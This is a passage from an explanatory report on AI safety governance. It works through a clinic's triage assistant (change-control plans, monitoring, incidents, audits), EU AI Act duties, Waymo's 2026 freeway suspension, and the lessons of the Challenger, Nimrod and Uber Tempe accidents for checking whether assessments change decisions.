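The answer depends heavily on what the first assessment anticipated, so providers have a reason to define its scope broadly. A broad scope is reasonable only if they also test across all of it. Schnurr recommends guidelines with examples on both sides of the line, which the Commission could adapt from its guidance on medical software. The paper belongs to a series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in where the line falls, although the views are Schnurr's own.

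Schnurr's hospital example shows how a harmless update to one system can cause problems in another. One program estimates the risk of each operation, and a second program, from another vendor, uses that estimate to set the alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its program to make it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward alarms may now work less well, because their vendor tested them with the old estimates. This can happen without a substantial modification to either program. A hospital should therefore check which other systems and people use a program's output whenever that program is updated.

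### Changes approved in advance

For systems that continue to learn after release, the AI Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more detailed procedure called a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI in December 2024. The manufacturer submits the plan together with its application to market the device. The plan has three parts:

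1. A **description of modifications** lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A **modification protocol** sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and introduce the update, with acceptance criteria for the tests.
3. An **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls those risks.

If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, provided that it follows the protocol and the new version passes the tests. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

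This lets the regulator examine the tests before anyone has a finished update to sell. But the regulator is approving versions that do not exist yet, so a weak test would let through a series of bad updates.

#### A plan for retraining the clinic's assistant

The clinic's board could attach a plan of this kind when it renews its approval in September.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | The supplier may retrain the labelling model up to four times a year on recent messages. The two labels, the languages and the underlying language model stay the same |
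| Data | A nurse who has not seen the assistant's label judges each message. No patient's messages appear in both the training and the test data |
| Test | The new version runs silently for four weeks beside the current one. It may miss at most four urgent messages and put at most 1 in 100 routine messages in the urgent queue. It must catch every message from past incidents |
| Introduction | Weekday mornings for one week, while receptionists also sort; then all approved hours |
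| Reversal | The old version stays ready for three months, and the safety nurse can restore it at once |
| Outside the plan | A failed test means keeping the old version. A new language, a new underlying model or a new use goes to the board |

The original silent trial allowed five missed urgent messages. The plan allows only four, because testing four versions a year gives bad versions more chances to pass. A version that misses 1 in 100 urgent messages would pass the original test about 3 per cent of the time. If all four versions in a year were that bad, the chance of at least one passing would be about 12 per cent. Allowing only four misses reduces that yearly chance to about 5 per cent.

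The stricter test also rejects more good versions. A version as accurate as the current assistant, which missed about 1 in 290 urgent messages in its trials, would pass only about two times in three. The clinic can accept this because it can keep using the current assistant, which already works, if an update fails the test.

### Finding missed emergencies

At its present accuracy, the assistant is expected to put about one urgent message a week in the routine queue. If patients began to describe their symptoms differently and the miss rate rose to 5 per cent, it would put two of the 40 daily urgent messages there, or 14 a week.

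The two-hourly checks should reveal this if nurses record every message they move to the urgent queue. Even if they noticed only half of the misses, the count would have an 83 per cent chance of reaching the limit of five in the first week. At the present miss rate, it would reach the limit by chance about once in six years. But a low count means little if nurses skip or rush their checks, so the clinic also needs a measure that does not depend on them.

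#### Random sampling

One option is for another nurse to read 100 routine messages carefully each day, chosen at random. The queue holds about 1,960 messages, ignoring the few false alarms, and two of them are urgent. The chance that the sample contains neither is

(1,860 / 1,960) × (1,859 / 1,959) ≈ 0.90

The nurse therefore has about a 10 per cent chance of finding a missed emergency each day, and finds the first after about ten days on average. By then, about 20 urgent messages have gone into the routine queue. The chance of finding none is 35 per cent over the first ten days and 5 per cent over four weeks.

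#### Targeted sampling

The nurse could instead read the 100 messages most likely to be wrong, such as those the assistant almost labelled urgent, those that mention a sore arm, and those from patients who wrote twice in a day. If these messages included half of the missed emergencies, the nurse would have a 75 per cent chance of finding at least one each day and would take 1.3 days on average to find one.

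However, the selection works only for errors that somebody anticipated. A list of heart symptoms will not catch a dangerous infection that the assistant has mistaken for flu. The clinic also cannot calculate the overall miss rate from messages it chose because they looked suspicious. It should spend most of the reading time on a targeted sample but also read a smaller random one.

#### Follow-up of patients

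The third option is to find out which patients went to hospital within three days of sending a message labelled routine. This can reveal errors nobody anticipated, including those made by the nurses. If a quarter of the patients with missed emergencies are admitted in that time, that makes three or four a week. If 1 in 1,000 of the other patients goes to hospital for an unrelated reason, that adds about 14 a week.

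A rise from 14 admissions to about 17 or 18 could easily be chance, so counting admissions is not enough. A doctor also has to read the messages, but there are only about 18 a week, and around one in five would be a missed emergency.

| Method | Messages to read per week | Average time to the first find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 700 | 10 days | Slow when errors are rare |
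| Targeted sample | 700 | 1.3 days | Overlooks unexpected kinds of error |
| Hospital follow-up | About 18 | About two days, plus the time until admission and the hospital's report | Overlooks patients who stay at home; some of the harm has already happened |

### Monitoring and incident duties in the EU

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and review experience from use to identify when corrective or preventive action is needed. They must base this work on a monitoring plan that is part of the system's technical documentation. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for the plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers can therefore fit the plan to their product, but they can also write a vague one. The clinic should specify in its contract which data it will send the supplier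 and how soon the supplier must respond.

A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" matters at the clinic, where a wrong label can harm a patient by delaying treatment.

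The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73* also sets final deadlines, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
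| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

An incomplete first report is acceptable if a complete one follows. Reports normally go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days. If one company developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, the report usually goes to the EU's AI Office. For medical devices, the Act requires reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own rules on injuries.

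After reporting the incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A supplier that immediately retrained the only copy of the faulty model could destroy the evidence, so it should keep the faulty version, with its settings and logs, even if the clinic has already gone back to an older one.

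According to Freshfields, a law firm, a deployer must take over the provider's duties if it cannot reach the provider, for instance because the provider does not answer within 24 hours. The clinic therefore needs the provider's emergency number and a draft report form. The Commission was due to issue guidance on serious incidents by August 2025 and published a draft that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

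The start date of these duties is less clear. Digital Policy Alert lists them as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in most regulated products. The Omnibus did not postpone this chapter of the Act, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is unclear which systems the reporting duties could cover.

### Waymo's freeway pause

Waymo's approval criteria include the ability to suspend part of its service, and the company stopped carrying passengers on freeways twice in 2026. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the first pause came in May, in connection with a recall over how its cars detected construction zones. In June, Waymo filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones. It resumed freeway service later in the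 year.

On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Potter describes footage in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down.

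On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted both of Waymo's permits, for commercial service and for driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The department called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway service in its other markets, where the order did not apply.

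| | Driverless on freeways | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| California | Suspended by the DMV, for both passengers and tests | City streets continue |
| Phoenix, Miami and Austin | Suspended by Waymo | City streets continue |

Waymo also planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County and the three cities in the table as the only places where Waymo had offered freeway rides.

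Waymo said that the construction zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. They would probably not have counted as serious incidents under the EU's definition. The DMV was right not to wait for an injury, because a car among road workers endangers them even if it hits no one. Waymo's overall record would not have revealed the problem either. Potter cites the company's figure of 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but an average over all its driverless miles can stay excellent while cars keep entering work zones.

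The May pause matters most for decisions about restarting, because the same hazard returned after Waymo had taken corrective action and resumed operations. Whatever evidence supported resuming did not show that the cars could reliably recognise a closed lane. The DMV now requires Waymo to demonstrate that its corrections work, including in construction zones and at emergency scenes, and has set no date for a decision.

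### From an incident back to the hazard analysis

One Sunday in July, a woman writes to the clinic that her indigestion tablets have stopped working. The assistant labels the message as routine. The next check of the queue is two hours late, and by the time a nurse phones, the woman is in hospital with lasting heart damage.

The clinic had always expected some wrong labels and relied on the nurses' checks to catch them. The investigators therefore look beyond the quickest explanation, that the assistant misread the message, and the quickest remedy, retraining it on similar ones. They also ask why the check was late. Only one nurse was on duty. The software had sent the alert that the STPA required for a late check, but it went to the project manager and the head of nursing, who don't work on Sundays.

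They take this back to each analysis:

- **STPA.** The analysts had already listed the wrong label as an unsafe control action. They add a new loss scenario, in which feedback goes to somebody who is off duty, and require alerts to reach the nurse in charge of the shift.
- **FMEA.** The team scores weekends separately, as it should flu outbreaks, and the wrong label moves from low to high Action Priority.
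- **Safety case.** The board can no longer use the record of punctual checks, which came only from weekday mornings, to support weekend use.

The analysts then look for the same fault elsewhere. The alarm for messages that have waited 15 minutes in the urgent queue also goes to the head of nursing, so it would have gone unanswered on a Sunday. Retraining the assistant would not have changed either alarm.

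Near misses deserve the same treatment. If a nurse had found the message after three hours and the woman had recovered fully, the clinic would have had no legal duty to report the fault but would still have needed to correct it.

### Who may stop a system, and who may restart it

The clinic's original gate plan lets the safety nurse suspend the assistant at once, but she does not work on Sundays either, so the nurse in charge of each shift needs the same power. Like the safety nurse, they should not need proof of danger to use it, and the clinic should not blame them if there was no danger. A patient could die while staff wait for proof, whereas an unnecessary stop takes up some hours of receptionists' time.

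Article 26 of the AI Act requires a deployer to suspend its use of a high-risk system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to believe the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions.

Stopping the assistant must itself be safe, so the receptionists who would resume sorting must be on call on Sundays too. The rule that sends "chest pain" to the urgent queue runs separately, so it stays on when the assistant is stopped. The nurse can also stop only the part that has failed, for example by turning off the drafts if they become unreliable and leaving the labels on.

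Restarting should be harder than stopping, because there is time to gather evidence before restarting. The original plan gives the director a day to decide whether to resume. That is enough after a false alarm, such as a faulty clock making one message appear to have waited an hour. After a serious injury or a confirmed breach of a limit, the risk is no longer the one the board accepted in May, so the board has to decide again, with the safety nurse's agreement.

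Evidence for restarting a system has to come from the conditions in which it failed. After the July incident, the board lets the assistant resume on weekdays once the alerts go to the nurse in charge. Before the board allows weekend use, the clinic must run the assistant silently for four weekends while receptionists sort the messages. The clinic must also trigger both alarms without warning the staff. If the nurse in charge does not respond to either alarm within ten minutes, the receptionists keep the weekend shifts.

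## Checking whether assessments change decisions

An auditor who visits the clinic in October will find a folder containing a control diagram, a table of scored failures, a safety case, trial results and a signed approval. A clinic that had chosen its launch date first and filled in the paperwork afterwards could produce the same folder. To tell whether the assessments affected the decision, the auditor has to work out what the clinic would have done without them. Nobody can observe that directly, but dates, earlier drafts and e-mails give clues.

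### Five tests

| Test | Records to compare | How people could game it | Counter-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assessment came before the decision | Dates of the files; the first contract, budget or announcement that assumed a launch | Write a thin early version and fill it in later | Read the version that existed on the day of the decision |
| Assessments delayed or altered some releases | Planned and actual dates and features | Announce a date nobody meant to keep, or add a risky feature in order to drop it | Ask what the change cost and who opposed it |
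| Teams met conditions on time | Due dates, results, and what followed a missed date | Choose easy conditions, extend deadlines, or mark unfinished work as closed | Repeat a few of the checks |
| Criteria stayed the same once results were in | Every version of the criteria | Keep the number but change what counts as a failure | Score the raw results again under the original definition |
| Dissent reached the accepting authority | The objectors' own words; the papers the authority received | Summarise an objection as "resolved", or leave likely objectors out of the meeting | Ask the objectors whether the summary is fair, and ask the authority to explain the objection |

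The auditor should pick the cases from the software's release log rather than from a list of completed reviews, because that list would omit any release that skipped its review.

A company may never have delayed a release because its engineers fix problems early. But if a review changed one release in ten on average, the chance of it leaving 30 in a row unchanged would be only about 4 per cent (0.9^30). After 30 such approvals, the auditor can therefore be fairly sure that the review changes fewer than one in ten. Earlier drafts may then show whether teams made changes because they expected the review. Setting a target for the number of delays would be a mistake, because teams would soon learn to delay releases just to meet it.

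Outsiders can apply the test on moving criteria only if companies keep old versions of their criteria and explain the changes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some AI companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. Without a record of changes and the reasons for them, an outsider can't easily tell whether a revision is sensible or merely lowers the standard.

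### Challenger and the burden of proof

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the O-rings in the booster joints would seal too slowly in the cold. The lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight had been 53°F (12°C), and the forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C).

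The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used testimony to reconstruct the teleconference held the evening before the launch. One NASA official said that Thiokol's advice against launching appalled him. Another objected to a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing ones. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. In that time, a senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended the launch. Challenger broke apart shortly after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

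Lund later explained the change of mind: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Until then, Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready. The engineers could not prove that the launch was unsafe. Roger Boisjoly, who argued hardest against it, had no data to quantify the danger, and previous flights had damaged O-rings without destroying a shuttle. Because the evidence was inconclusive, the outcome depended on which side had to prove its case.

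An auditor can check for this by reading the minutes to see whether the chair asked "Have we shown that it is safe?" or "Can anyone show that it is unsafe?" The two questions lead to opposite decisions when there is little data. The testers who felt that OpenAI's GPT-4o update was slightly off were in much the same position as Boisjoly. The clinic's gate plan avoids the problem by requiring "hold" or "stop" whenever the evidence for going ahead is insufficient.

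Other checks would also have shown that risk assessments were not changing decisions before the Challenger launch. NASA had placed a constraint on launches in July 1985 because of O-ring damage, but the manager of the booster project waived it for six flights in a row. The officials above him did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The readiness paperwork for the flight was several inches thick but did not mention the O-ring problem. The booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the erosion was never entered in the system that tracked anomalies from flight to flight. According to the Presidential Commission, managers who had failed to fix the joint came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk.

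At the end of the teleconference, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody spoke, although minutes earlier two engineers at Thiokol had argued against the launch. An auditor should therefore not take silence at the final meeting as agreement. The Presidential Commission also found that no one had thought to invite a safety representative.

The commission concluded that the top officials would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. The documents and testimony firmly establish that the objections did not reach those officials. What they would have done if they had known is less certain, because after seven deaths hardly anyone would testify that they would have launched anyway.

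### Nimrod and the safety case that assumed safety

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had escaped, most probably during refuelling in the air, and a hot duct ignited it. The British government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

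The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod, drawn up between 2001 and 2005. The executive summary of *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* describes how the people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and did not tell its customer this at the handover. The fire hazard from the duct was both open and unclassified. The ministry's own team later rated it "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

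The assumption was weaker than it sounded because the permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling dated only from about 1989, so most of the early flights were made without it. In November 2004, a duct of the same kind had also ruptured on another Nimrod. That rupture would have given the team reason to examine the ducts if it had been trying to find out whether the aircraft was safe, rather than completing a document to confirm what it already believed.

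An auditor can ask the team that wrote a safety case what they learned from it and which part of the design or procedure they changed as a result. If the answer to both is "nothing", the case may have been a formality. A team could prepare for these questions by saving a small, harmless discovery to report. The auditor can also pick a hazard at random and ask each signatory to explain it, which is harder to rehearse for. The auditor should also count the hazards that were still open when the signatories signed.

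Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. This is a stronger causal claim than most inquiries make, and it is plausible because the duct and the refuelling equipment could have been inspected. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil and gas industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) recalled recommending that the armed forces retain safety cases but rename them "risk cases", keep them short and write them in-house. MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual from Britain's military aviation regulator, now has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case.

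### The Tempe crash and the missing safety organisation

In March 2018, Uber's self-driving car unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division. On the evening of 18 March, one of its test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency but was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

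The official investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), identified the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed the company's inadequate risk assessment and its poor supervision of operators. In the months before the crash, Uber's unit had relied more and more on one person's attention:

- Engineers switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during tests, because the radars might interfere with each other.
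- They programmed the car to wait a second before braking hard, so that false alarms would not make it stop suddenly.
- The software did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crossing, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.
- About five months before the crash, managers reduced the crew from two people to one, which allowed them to run more cars.

Each choice had a reason, but nobody was responsible for assessing their combined effect. The head of operations doubled as safety manager but had no experience in safety management, and the unit had no formal safety plan. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the unit caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. The real number was probably higher, because supervisors mostly checked the camera recordings only after someone had reported a possible violation. The unit dismissed nine of the operators and retrained the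 other nine, but despite this warning it still relied on a lone operator to stay alert.

An auditor can test for this weakness by listing every decision in the past year that removed or weakened a safeguard and asking who assessed the remaining safeguards together. If nobody can name a person, the organisation fails the test, however careful its individual assessments were. An organisation could appoint a safety manager with no staff or access just to have a name to give, so the auditor should also ask what that person has changed.

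Part of the causal evidence is unusually good. Researchers re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a standard car of the same model. Volvo's braking system either avoided the dummy or slowed the car considerably before impact. Investigators also calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. They inferred from the gaps they found that a safety department would have kept the braking system on or the second operator in the car. This inference is reasonable but less certain, because no such experiment could test it.

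Uber's unit later created an independent safety department, restored the second operator and left Volvo's braking system on. By the time of the report, it was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 miles per hour, far too little driving to show whether these changes prevented crashes. Another developer has since acquired the unit, according to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

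### Research on safety work

Accident reports are a biased sample because they leave out organisations that had no accident, whether those organisations had strong safety departments or had the same weaknesses and were lucky. The reports can show how a process fails, but not how often it fails or how much a remedy would help.

The safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan distinguish "safety work", which is everything an organisation does in the name of safety, such as meetings, audits and forms, from the "safety of work", which is whether people get hurt. They argue that much safety work also serves other purposes, such as showing customers and regulators that the organisation cares, so it can continue for years without protecting anyone. With colleagues, they use the term "safety clutter" for procedures and documents that do not make operations safer. Clutter builds up when forms duplicate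 one another, when organisations apply a rule made for dangerous tasks to harmless ones, and when instructions become more detailed than the task requires.

This work is mainly conceptual. It explains how safety activity could be useless but does not measure how much of it is. An organisation can test a form it suspects is useless by dropping it in half its teams for three months and checking whether their decisions differ from those of the other teams. It should not test a safeguard against rare disasters this way, because three months without a disaster would not show that the safeguard is unnecessary.

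For AI companies, most of the evidence is about people who assess risks but cannot act on them. Martelaro and colleagues, cited by Rismani and colleagues, interviewed eight practitioners about hazard analysis and found that teams had too little incentive to do it, that the industry moved too fast, and that people underestimated the effort of building a robust system. The sample was very small, but the 30 people interviewed in 2022 and the IBM developers interviewed more recently described similar obstacles. The 2025 study of data scientists who ignored their governance team's templates is better evidence in one respect, because it drew on meetings held at the organisation as well as people's recollections.

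Together, these studies support the claim that assessors without authority often fail to change a product. They do not show that authority would reduce harm, because none of them compared teams with and without it. Assessors also have a reason to blame bad outcomes on their own lack of power. A company with 20 product teams could run a fairer test by giving 10 of them, chosen at random, a binding review six months before the rest. It could then compare how many releases each group altered and how many serious faults customers found.

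### Remedies for weak incentives

Mandatory reviews address the problem of teams that never ask for a review. But NASA's reviews before the Challenger launch were mandatory, and the agency still launched after following the required procedure. Teams can also avoid a mandatory review by splitting a large change into small ones or giving it a harmless name, as the clinic's supplier did, perhaps innocently, when it described a new language model as a change of style. Mandatory reviews are worth having for decisions that are hard to reverse, provided that somebody outside the team decides which decisions qualify.

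**Separate reporting lines** let a safety officer bypass managers and report directly to the accepting authority. This addresses what went wrong on the night before the Challenger launch, when the managers who disagreed with the engineers also controlled what their superiors heard. Independence removes a reason to stay silent, but reviewers also need the time and curiosity to examine what they are approving. In the Nimrod case, QinetiQ was outside both the manufacturer and the project team and still approved reports it had not read.

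**Pay and promotion** are the most neglected of the remedies. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead, whereas earlier you had to be on top of airworthiness. Removing the conflicting incentive is safer than paying people for safety, because a bonus for few incidents discourages staff from reporting them, and a bonus for hazards found produces long lists of trivial ones. Nobody who accepts a risk should earn more if the launch is on time, and a team should not lose its bonus because a review delayed the launch. This costs little, although no study cited here has measured its effect in AI companies.

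**Protected reporting** works only if people are able to report problems and can do so without serious harm to themselves. Uber's unit encouraged operators to report their own violations and those of colleagues. But operators could lose their jobs for using a phone at the wheel, and once they drove alone, no colleague was in the car to notice. Haddon-Cave recommends a "just culture", which holds people to account for their actions without making them afraid to admit a mistake. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, and someone has to investigate them all. That burden seems small compared with the information an organisation would otherwise lose.

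**Outside audits** make the other remedies more likely to last, especially in companies with no internal audit. An auditor who reads only the documents can't tell whether they match what the company does, so the contract should let the auditor choose the cases, see raw results and speak to staff without their managers. The company usually pays the auditor, which is a further conflict of interest. A regulator or an independent board committee could reduce it by appointing the auditor instead.

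An organisation that can afford only some of these measures should begin with a separate reporting line and the change to bonuses. Both are cheap and address the pressures that kept objections from the people in charge. A start-up with five employees cannot have a truly separate reporting line, so it would do better to pay an outside reviewer to assess its riskiest release.

### Whether regulation breeds box-ticking

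Supporters of regulation argue that companies under commercial pressure will not adopt these remedies voluntarily. When Uber tested in Tempe, the federal government had no safety standards for automated driving, and investigators listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash. A legal duty also keeps careless companies from undercutting careful ones.

Good regulation does not have to prescribe every step. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* defends the British practice of requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators. It argues that this practice makes companies take much more responsibility for their risks than before, and that detailed rules could never have kept up with the technology.

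Sujan (2016) notes the criticism that poor safety cases contributed to accidents by encouraging a tick-box approach, and cites studies that found a lack of evidence for the value of safety cases in regulatory oversight. For example, British regulations introduced in September 2002 made a safety case compulsory for military aircraft, but the Nimrod's safety case missed the main danger. Haddon-Cave warns that following long regulations gives people false comfort and draws their attention from the problem to the process.

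Both sides have evidence, and the examples differ in what the authorities did with the assessments. Requiring an assessment reliably gets one written, but whether anyone thinks harder about the risks depends on what happens after it is submitted. After the Tempe crash, the investigators recommended that the federal road safety agency require developers to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, and that the agency evaluate each one. The second recommendation matters more. A regulator with few staff would do better to examine three release decisions a year in depth, chosen without notice, than to collect a 300-page file on every product.

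### An audit of the clinic's log

The clinic keeps a log of its decisions about the assistant. In October the auditor compares seven entries with other records.

| Date | Entry in the log | What the auditor finds elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Board approves the acceptance criteria | The file dates from that day, and the silent trial began two days later |
| 12 May | Board approves full use with three conditions; one doctor dissents | The safety case dates from 4 May. The minutes contain the objection in the doctor's own words |
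| 9 June | Condition on hours met; use on nights and weekends begins | No urgent message had waited more than 30 minutes, but all the data came from weekday daytimes |
| 30 June | Drill complete: nurses missed 4 of 200 drafts; drafting function stays on | The score sheet dates from 9 July and lists six misses. The head of nursing had reclassified two of them as "unclear, not unsafe" |
| 20 July | Safety nurse suspends the assistant after Sunday's injury | From 8.40 that morning, every label the nurses saw came from a receptionist |
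| 30 July | Polish test failed, with five misses in 313; receptionists continue to sort Polish messages | The clinic ran the test once, and the rota confirms that receptionists still do the sorting |
| 28 September | Board renews its approval; "no outstanding objections" | A week earlier, the safety nurse had asked the project manager to wait, because the plan for a flu outbreak named no receptionists. The board never saw the e-mail |

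Assessments have changed some decisions. The board set its criteria before the trial and approved a narrower release than the project manager wanted. Because of the failed Polish test, receptionists still do a task that the clinic had hoped to save money on. People who only wanted the paperwork would probably not have accepted these drawbacks.

The entry for 9 June passes the test on conditions because the staff met the condition honestly and on time. But the data came from weekday daytimes, so it could not show that a Sunday alert would go to people who were off duty. The clinic could meet the board's condition without learning anything about weekends, and a patient was harmed on a weekend. For each condition, the auditor should therefore also ask what result would have exposed the danger.

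The drill fails two tests because it took place nine days after the deadline and someone changed the definition of a miss once the results were in. Under the original definition, the nurses missed six drafts, two more than the limit, so the clinic should have switched off the drafting function in July. The head of nursing may have sincerely thought the two drafts were harmless, but the person responsible for meeting a condition should not also judge whether it was met.

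In September the safety nurse's objection reached the project manager but went no further, much as the Thiokol engineers' objections stopped with the managers of the booster project. The project manager says the two of them discussed the rota and settled the matter, but the safety nurse does not remember settling it.

The auditor takes these findings to the chair of the board. The approval of 12 May expired on 30 September, and renewing it required a valid drill result and a workable plan for an outbreak. The board had neither, so it withdraws the renewal. The assistant goes back to weekday mornings, receptionists sort every message as well, and the drafting function is turned off. Before the board votes again, a nurse from another clinic will score a new drill, and the safety nurse will speak to the board in person.
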